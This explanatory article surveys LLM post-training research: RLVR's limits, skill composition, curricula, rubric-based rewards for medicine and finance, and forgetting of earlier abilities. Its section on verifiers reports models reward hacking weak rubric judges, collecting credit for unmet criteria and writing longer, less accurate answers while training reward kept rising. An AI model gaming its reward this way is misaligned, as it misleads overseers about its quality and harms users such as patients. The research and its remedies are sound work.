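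The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including chains of more than two functions, which were longer than any in training. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either. They argue that a base model catches up when given many attempts only on tasks where it already does fairly well.

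A model that has the separate skills cannot always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this on linked arithmetic problems, where each problem uses the result of the one before. After SFT that included two-part problems, reinforcement learning substantially improved performance on problems with three to five parts. It brought no improvement when SFT included no combined examples, even though the model had the individual skills.

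*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each one but usually failed problems that needed two of them together. On problems that required a new strategy, their accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

These results may differ because reinforcement learning can build on a combination only if the model sometimes gets it right by chance, as Gemma did in Qu's experiments. Small details of the task and of the model's earlier training may affect whether this ever happens.

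A short period of SFT can supply those first successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested chains of four string functions. SFT on combined examples brought accuracy to about 40% on one set of functions and 48% on another, and reinforcement learning then raised these figures to about 50% and 61%. Without the SFT, accuracy under reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, even with twice as many training tokens.

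Some combinations are also harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 36 from 3, 5 and 7 with (5 + 7) × 3. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and write expressions with new structures. They learned expressions that split the work evenly, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before deeply nested ones. They still struggled when most of the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

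### A curriculum with a little help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, tried to make problems that a model fails on every attempt usable for training. They had the model attempt each of about 1,950 training problems 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few problems that the model solved rarely or never. After SFT on these solutions, they ran GRPO on problems near the limit of the model's ability. They did this three times, using 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions each time.

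Across five models and three mathematics tests, the procedure raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model's failures separately, the original models had failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts at each. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these but could no longer solve 38 problems that the original models had solved.

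The training combined reinforcement learning with the teacher's solutions, which may have supplied the new methods. The researchers did not test SFT on those solutions without reinforcement learning, or their choice of problems without the teacher, so we cannot tell how much each part contributed.

Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved 16.7% of the AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 74.7% for the same model on six mathematics tests. A short length limit or an unsuitable prompt could produce such low scores. If either did, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish answers within the limit or write them in the expected form.

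The average effect of ordinary RLVR is near zero, but it also varies widely across models and benchmarks. RLVR raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on MATH-500 by 18.2 points, so it can change which problems a model can solve.

### Controlling what the model has seen

Researchers who start from a public base model usually don't know exactly what was in its pretraining text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this by pretraining their own models, with 100 million parameters each, on synthetic arithmetic problems. This let them set the number of operations in each problem and the story around it, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

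**Difficulty.** The researchers first pretrained a model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then used GRPO on problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches Yue and colleagues' finding. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128, by up to 42%. This range, which the researchers call the model's "edge of competence", was just beyond what pretraining had covered, but the base model could still occasionally solve some of the problems.

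In another experiment, researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used a second kind of story, which appeared only in very simple problems. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on both kinds of story at many levels of difficulty. When the second kind had made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve harder problems with that kind of story. When it had made up 1%, the model could solve even those with 20 operations. Simple examples were enough because the model could already reason through long problems with the first kind of story.

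For a hospital, this suggests that pretraining need not include difficult dosing cases but should cover the basic terms and units. We don't know whether 1% is enough for a real medical specialty, because these models are tiny and handling a new story around an arithmetic problem is much easier than learning a new field.

The researchers also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations in both stages. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. During mid-training, the model learned how to solve problems at the edge of its competence, so reinforcement learning had more correct solutions to reinforce from the start.

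Using only 20% of the computation for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but a larger share worked better on the hardest problems.

These experiments help reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Reinforcement learning makes success more reliable on problems that pretraining covers well, and it can also teach the model to solve problems slightly beyond that range by building longer solutions from familiar steps.

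### Choosing training problems

The useful range of difficulty follows from the way GRPO calculates advantages. A group teaches the model something only if it contains both a correct and a wrong solution. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and its $G$ attempts are independent, the chance of such a mixed group is:

$$q=1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

| Success rate on one attempt | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed |
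|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 95% | 34% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

Problems that the model solves about half the time give the most mixed groups, but their solutions are already easy to find. The model can learn more from harder problems, and each rare success gets a larger advantage, but more of the computation goes to groups from which the model learns nothing. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, 64 attempts give a mixed group 47% of the time. Yue and colleagues found that increasing the group size from 8 to 32 slightly raised pass@k, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

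The practical rule is to train on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves. A developer can apply it like this:

1. Sample many answers to each candidate problem from the exact model that will go through reinforcement learning.
2. Remove problems that it almost always solves, and give priority to those that it fails on most attempts but solves at least once.
3. Set aside problems that it never solves. Use mid-training, or SFT on a few full solutions to similar problems, then test the model on them again.
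4. Include problems that combine several skills if users will need the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* recommends this for software agents too, because an agent often has to use the output of one tool as the input to the next.
5. Repeat the sampling during training, since problems that were once too hard may have come within reach.

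Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend selecting and retesting problems in much the same way. A model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of about 1.2% on it, in which case roughly one in eleven groups of eight attempts would contain a success. Developers with enough computing power may therefore want to keep some apparently impossible problems in the training set.

A suitable problem for the nurse's model might be to calculate a dose from a child's weight, the guideline and the strength of the syrup, provided the model already gets it right one time in ten. A model that lacks the guideline needs it before training on such problems.

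### Gains that do not depend on the right answer

A rising score does not prove that the model learned from correct answers. According to Du and colleagues' summary of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025), even rewards that do not reflect whether an answer is correct can improve accuracy by bringing out what a model learned in pretraining.

Better formatting alone could produce such a gain. Suppose a model can already calculate a dose but often writes its answer outside the box that the verifier reads. Rewarding every boxed answer, right or wrong, would raise the model's score without teaching it anything about doses.

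Du and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics and graded its answers with and without regard to format. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. The share in the required format rose from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the share that were correct in any format changed much less.

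They then identified patterns in the model's internal activity that reinforcement learning had strengthened, most of them connected with layout and the start of new steps. Strengthening the same patterns in the original model, without further training, raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2%. Short training runs like this one may therefore be better evidence about formatting than about reasoning.

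A developer can test for these effects by repeating the training with random rewards. If checked rewards raise a model's score from 60% to 75%, and random ones raise it to 72%, rewarding correct answers accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points. Grading answers without regard to format also helps, as does repeating the experiment with a different family of models. Many of these studies use Qwen models, which respond to reinforcement learning far better than Llama models do. Zhang, Neubig and Yue think mid-training may explain the difference.

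Even an accurate check of the final answer can reward bad reasoning. A model might make two mistakes that cancel out and still reach the correct answer of 7.5 ml. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue included the correctness of each step in the reward, pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4% to 5%, and the solutions contained fewer structural errors. They could check each step automatically because they had generated the problems themselves. Few real medical or legal questions come with a complete list of correct steps.

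### The question of scale

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many used only a few hundred training steps. Judging by SemiAnalysis's estimates of their compute, the leading labs use far more reinforcement learning.

There is a little evidence from larger models. In a talk on their work, Yue and colleagues say they reached the same conclusion in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a 2025 Mistral model that was close to the frontier in reasoning at the time. But they limit their claim to current RLVR methods in the open-source community, and suggest that larger models, more varied tasks, better exploration and tool use might change the result.

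Frontier systems have since solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, solved several of Paul Erdős's problems. Results like these show that a model can produce new knowledge, not just repeat solutions from its training text.

*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that the credit for such knowledge belongs to the AI system, not to the people who wrote the text it was pretrained on. It draws on Donald Campbell's theory that knowledge grows through blind variation and selective retention, much as species evolve. In RLVR, the model's attempts provide the variation, the verifier selects the successful ones, and the weight updates retain them.

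This describes GRPO well and explains how a series of small selections could lead to something new. But the attempts come from a pretrained model, so we can't tell from the theory how much of the result the base model could already produce.

It is hard to judge whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities the base model already has or extends them. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raised its success rate on each step to 99%, it would complete the proof 13% of the time. Training would have elicited steps the model could usually do already, yet extended its abilities to a proof it would almost certainly never have produced in a realistic number of attempts. Small studies with shorter problems could easily miss this effect.

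However, a frontier system's solution to an open problem does not show that reinforcement learning made the difference. Such a system also has a larger and better pretrained model, and its developers may have used mid-training and distillation. It can use much more computation on each problem and may have tools for searching or for checking its work. People may also choose which problems to give it and which attempts to follow up.

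To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a laboratory would have to give the base model the same problems and tools as the finished system, a good prompt, and a very large number of attempts. It could then repeat the test on copies of the model saved at different points in reinforcement learning. If the later copies solved problems that the base model never solved, even when the base model was given as much computation as the training had used, that would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had extended the model's abilities.

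## Reinforcement learning against expert rubrics

Most questions in medicine, law and finance have no single correct answer that a program can check. A parent who asks what to do about a child's fever needs to know what dose to give, how urgent the situation is and what to watch for, and two good replies may share hardly any wording. Reinforcement learning can still work if an expert, or another model, lists what a good reply should contain.

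A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. During training, a judge model checks each reply against each criterion, and a formula combines its verdicts into a reward for GRPO. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) points out that the answer check in RLVR is a rubric with one criterion.

### From criteria to a reward

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations. Few developers can afford to have experts write that many criteria for their training data, so many have a model write them from a reference answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) says that criteria should be explicit, organised, independent of each other and possible to check.

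A criterion is easier to check if it includes the expected content. With "gives the dose as 7.5 ml", a verifier can check the answer without access to the guideline, whereas "gives the dose" lets it credit any number. Models often leave out such details when they write rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for testing financial research agents. Its rubrics included the value an expert had specified for 81% of the expert criteria in one test, but 41% in another.

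The usual reward is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y)=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the verifier finds that reply $y$ meets it and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something the reply should not do.

Suppose a parent asks how much of the syrup to give a feverish child who weighs 12 kg. The rubric has four criteria: the reply gives the dose as 7.5 ml (+5), lists signs that need urgent care (+3), uses plain language (+2), and advises doubling the next dose after a missed one (−5). The positive weights add up to 10.

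| Reply | 7.5 ml (+5) | Urgent signs (+3) | Plain language (+2) | Double dose (−5) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | yes | yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| Leaves out the dose | no | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Gives the dose as 75 ml | no | yes | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Correct, but advises doubling | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| Gives only the dose, in jargon | yes | no | no | no | 0.5 |

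The last four replies get the same reward, although one contains a tenfold overdose. The model would learn nothing from a GRPO group made up of these four.

Some developers instead award points for each mistake a reply avoids. An empty reply would then earn 5 of 15 points for not advising a double dose.

### How a rubric differs from a comparison

A rubric scores each answer separately and shows which criteria it met, whereas a preference comparison shows only which of two answers a rater liked better. Once an expert has written a rubric, it can be used to grade any number of attempts, while a rater has to read every new pair. Detailed criteria can also reveal how a model fails. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) used them to find that agents often failed to page through incomplete search results.

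On the other hand, a rater can object to any fault in an answer, including ones that nobody thought to put in a rubric. As in RLVR, a rubric can reward the right dose only after the model has written that dose in an answer.

A single rubric score can also mix domain competence with presentation. If the model that gave only the dose learns to use plain language, its reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7, although its medical advice is the same. Developers can avoid mistaking this gain for greater medical competence by reporting separate subtotals for facts, safety and style.

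### Reported gains

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge in these runs read the whole rubric and gave each answer one score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weights.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9 |
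| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the plain judge's score by about 8 points, and adding a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. In separate runs, a fixed list of generic criteria worked worse than rubrics written for each prompt. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so it closely matches the training. But rubric training on science questions also improved accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test, with a relative gain of up to 7% over the plain judge's score.

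In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to make machine-written rubrics more reliable. Three models from different companies each proposed 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt, and a fourth model kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who did not know which method had produced each criterion, rated 99.3% of the resulting criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. This check covered only 17 questions.

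The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 5,166 prompts. They also changed the scoring to penalize wrong statements more than omissions. When all eight answers in a GRPO group received the same reward, another judge compared them in pairs. The table shows the effect of each step on HealthBench-Hard (the benchmark's hardest questions), on the average of six medical tests, and on IFEval.

| Version | HealthBench-Hard | Medical average | IFEval |
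|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.30 | 45.98 | 87.25 |
| Rubrics from one model (range of three runs) | 23.56–26.02 | 47.51–48.93 | 80.59–82.81 |
| Rubrics that three models agreed on | 32.71 | 49.26 | 45.29 |
| Plus a penalty for wrong statements | 36.40 | 51.51 | 44.36 |
| Plus comparisons to break ties | 38.98 | 51.76 | 74.68 |

The final score of 38.98 slightly exceeds the 37.30 of InfiMed-ORBIT, an earlier rubric method that used 28,000 prompts. But almost all of the improvement in the medical average came from HealthBench-Hard, and the average gain on the other five tests was only 0.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models used to write the rubrics, scored just 15.97 on HealthBench-Hard. Yet it answered 84% of the questions correctly on MedMCQA, a medical exam, compared with 59% for the trained model. A high HealthBench-Hard score therefore seems to depend heavily on what a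 model includes in its answers, as well as on its medical knowledge.

Breaking ties affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups, yet the IFEval score rose by 30 points. Each version had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In finance, the evidence is less direct. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment firm Vanguard had their experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain the grades. They turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether a query kept the user's meaning. They then trained a small Qwen model to rewrite queries, using a reward that combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the answer.

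| Method | Answer found in the top three results (%) |
|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91 |
| Reward of 1 or 0 for finding the answer | 67.96 |
| Graded search reward, no rubric | 71.94 |
| Graded search reward plus rubric | 74.00 |

The rubric added about two points. With the 1-or-0 reward, rewards differed within only 6.5% of the untrained model's groups, compared with about 44% for the combined reward. But the questions came from Natural Questions, a general collection of web searches, so the experiment didn't test financial knowledge or advice.

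### When the verifier is wrong

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and their main evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated how much a model can gain by exploiting such a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, about 19,800 science prompts, with machine-written rubrics. In each field they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping everything else the same.

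GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a panel that graded the same answers against the same rubrics. On medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers found the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and calculated:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

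With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the medical model's new credit came from criteria that no panel judge thought it had met. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. With the weak verifier, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

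HealthBench, which played no part in the training, showed the same difference between the medical runs.

| Training step | Weak verifier (%) | Strong verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The model trained against the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while its training reward kept rising. It still finished well above its starting score, so it had learned something useful from the weak verifier before exploitation became dominant.

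The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the verifier made. In 36% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole, such as two warning signs when the criterion required three. In 35%, it treated something the answer only implied as stated. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

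The panel can also be wrong. In a separate check against medical and science experts, its members and the strong verifier all scored around 80 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, while the weak verifier scored about 75.

### When the rubric is incomplete

An accurate verifier can still reward the wrong behaviour if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong verifier to the original model. When the judges were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

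| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria for including something, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%.

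Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for inclusion contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly differed. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

The researchers told the judges to focus especially on factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have enlarged the preference for the original model. No doctors compared the answers. The effect was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

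*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal with Qwen3-4B. Training raised the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. When given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message.

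The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Reminding a parent to give the child water can add as much to the score as deciding correctly whether the child needs an ambulance, and it is much easier to learn. A model can therefore offset a wrong decision about the ambulance by adding easy advice. Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise what the rubrics leave out, and both explanations can be true.

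### Repairing the reward

A stronger verifier is the simplest remedy, though it costs more to run. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, it reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

**Checking that the content is there.** Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Their method asks the judge for three scores on each criterion and uses the lowest:

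$$\rho=\min(\text{satisfaction},\ \text{coverage},\ \text{support})$$

Coverage measures whether the required content appears in the answer, and support measures whether the evidence backs it. A reply that says the dose depends on the child's weight but doesn't give a dose should get no credit for coverage, even if it sounds satisfactory. The method also rewrites unclear criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model often fails.

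Across three models, MetaRubric beat GRPO with a fixed rubric by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, and by 2.46 to 3.19 points on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard. Part of this advantage may come from a weak baseline, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, came within 2 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA for all three models and slightly beat it on HealthBench-Hard for one. Removing the coverage and support checks lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points, so the checks account for only part of the gain.

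**Penalising errors.** ConRub-Med scores each criterion +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, then averages the scores. On the three positive criteria for the parent's question, a reply that leaves out the dose scores 0.67 and one that wrongly says 75 ml scores 0.33. This scoring change raised the HealthBench-Hard score by 3.69 points.

Listing specific mistakes in advance has worked less well. Gunjal and colleagues got the same score, 37.2%, with and without their negative criteria. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which mistakes will matter. Three-way scoring avoids this problem because the judge can penalise any wrong statement about a listed item, but it may miss errors on subjects that no criterion covers.

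*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how criteria are combined into a reward by grouping related ones and giving credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a group. Each group also has a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the original model's 54.1. Having the judge give one score for the whole rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did, worked about as well (36.7). Making answers 42% shorter barely helped (27.1), so length alone does not explain the problem. SFT on example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3, which suggests that the reward, not the data, caused the damage.

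In law, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) sorts criteria by role. Some cover the core of an answer, such as its legal basis; others give bonuses or penalties; and a few determine whether another criterion applies. Developers can also repair faulty rubrics before training, as in *RubricArmor* (2026), or leave out a random selection of criteria at each step, as in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), so that the rubric varies from step to step.

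**Stopping in time.** Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric $C$ in the prompt, had the model write answers, and measured how likely the same model was to write those answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x,C)}{|y|}\right]$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The signal is normally negative and rises towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak verifier's reward kept rising until about the end of training, so it didn't indicate when to stop earlier. For the three model sizes trained with the weak verifier, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, out of 100, while using the training reward to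 decide when to stop lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

The signal needs no outside judge, but it depends on the same rubric. If the rubric rewards long, overloaded answers, the signal can keep improving as the model learns to write them. A hospital would still need clinicians to read some answers without referring to the rubric.

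## Combining the stages without losing earlier abilities

If a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of dosing questions, each answered with a single number, the model may get better at doses but start answering worried parents with a bare number or complying with requests it used to refuse. Researchers call such losses forgetting, and the alignment tax of preference training is one example.

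Forgetting happens because the same weights serve every task, while the training loss measures only the new one. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises this loss fastest, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient for some earlier ability. A small training step moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so the loss on the earlier ability changes by about:

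$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

The earlier ability also improves if the two gradients mostly align. It gets worse if they conflict, and the decline doesn't show up in the training loss. Refusals are especially likely to get worse, because a dosing dataset contains no requests that the model should refuse and every example therefore rewards answering.

### How much models forget

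Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting in nearly 30 public models by comparing each with the model it started from on close to 100 sets of questions. They counted losses and gains separately because the two can cancel out in an average. For example, a model could score 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, even though 12% of its answers changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right.

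Some of those changes are luck, since a model may guess correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The researchers subtract an estimate of this effect:

$$F_{\text{true}}=F-\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Here $F$ is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, $a$ is accuracy, and $k$ is the number of options. The fraction estimates the share of questions the model first got right by guessing. In the example it is 0.3/3, or 10%. The model later gets 30% of questions wrong, so lucky guesses account for 30% of that 10%, or 3 of the 12 percentage points. The table gives the corrected figures for some of the models.

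| Training | Models | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion parameters | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Chat training of a base model | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3 to 32 billion | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ, 32 billion | 5.4 | 10.3 |
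| Reasoning training on about 1,000 examples | LIMO and s1.1, 32 billion | 2.6–3.9 | 5.8–6.2 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, mixed subjects | OpenThinker2, 32 billion | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning, 7 and 14 billion | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
| Large-scale reasoning training, mathematics only | OpenMath2, 8 billion | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Models trained on narrow data forgot the most. Model size explains part of the difference, since larger models often forgot less, but the pattern also holds among models of the same size. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mixed subjects, lost 8.4%, while the code-only model of that size lost 17.7%.

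Some of this forgetting is a change in the form of the answer. Code models sometimes put the answer inside a Python program, or gave a number when the question required a letter. Harmon and colleagues used another model to extract such answers, which reduced the most extreme losses but did not change the overall pattern. The knowledge may therefore still be in the weights even when the model no longer gives users the right answer.

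### Safety after harmless training

Training on harmless material can also weaken safety behaviour. Harmon and colleagues grouped questions about ethics, truthfulness and harmful content. The 7-billion-parameter code model lost the ability to answer 14.2% of these questions correctly and gained it for 8.6%. OpenMath2 lost 19.5% and gained 4.0%, although it could answer only about 36% at the start. OpenThinker2, which had broader training data, gained slightly more than it lost.

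These are multiple-choice questions, so they test whether a model recognises a safe answer, not whether it refuses a dangerous request. The form of the answers may also account for some of the losses.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) argue in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code late in training erodes the safety behaviour a model learned during SFT. Their results give this only modest support. On five safety tests, which include harmful requests and attempts to trick a model into complying, a model trained on all subjects together averaged 92.8%, compared with 94.0% for one whose subjects they trained separately. Reinforcement learning raised the safety score of a model trained only on mathematics from 72.7% to 75.4%, while the code model's score fell from 77.3% to 75.3%.

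The risk seems to depend on the data and on how much other data is mixed with it. A hospital should therefore repeat its safety tests after every stage of training, even one that uses only arithmetic data.

### Which model to start from

A developer can add domain knowledge to a base model and then teach it to chat, or specialise a finished chat model. Zeng and Huang (2026) tried both routes to a statistics model in *StatLLaMA*, using Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems), 287 multiple-choice questions from AP Statistics (an introductory college-level course) and ARC (school science questions).

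| Training | GSM8K (%) | AP Statistics (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.9 | 26.1 | 42.2 |
| Base, continued pretraining, SFT, DPO | 27.9 | 26.5 | 43.3 |
| Base, continued pretraining, chat training, SFT, DPO | 27.0 | 26.1 | 43.2 |
| Meta's chat model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| Chat model, SFT | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Chat model, SFT, DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Chat model, SFT, DPO, brief further SFT | 58.8 | 41.5 | 40.6 |

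Statistics performance improved when training started from the chat model, but hardly at all when it started from the base model. Even so, the final model answered only about 11 more statistics questions correctly than Meta's chat model, and it scored 5.6 points lower on GSM8K.

DPO recovered much of the mathematical ability lost during SFT. About half of its training pairs were mathematics problems, so the recovery may come from practice at mathematics as much as from preference optimisation itself. The last stage had to be very short. Training for 150 steps on questions from a statistics forum and a database of statistical concepts barely changed the GSM8K score, but a full pass through this data lowered it to 56.3%.

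The experiment provides less evidence about whether facts should come before chat training. Continued pretraining used only about 7,500 excerpts from papers and 1,200 definitions, and the researchers' own chat training, with 115,000 examples, was far less extensive than Meta's.

With more data, the base model can be a good starting point. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) adapted the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to Estonian with about 48 billion tokens of continued pretraining, which raised its average on Estonian tests from 54.0 to 69.5. After SFT on 766,000 examples and then DPO, the resulting chat model averaged 57.6 on a different set of Estonian tests, compared with 51.0 for Meta's chat model.

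Adding facts first also lets the later chat training repair any damage to how the model responds. Li and Lee (2024) found that continued pretraining of already aligned models harmed their abilities and changed how they responded. A chat model is the more practical starting point for a developer with a few thousand documents, while a developer with billions of tokens and a good chat dataset can start with the base model.

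Preference optimisation usually comes after SFT, but running them in sequence weakens some earlier abilities. Fernando and colleagues (2024), cited by Harmon and colleagues, measured a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test. Fernando and colleagues propose optimising both objectives at once, so that the model keeps training on the example answers while it learns from comparisons.

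### Putting reinforcement learning first

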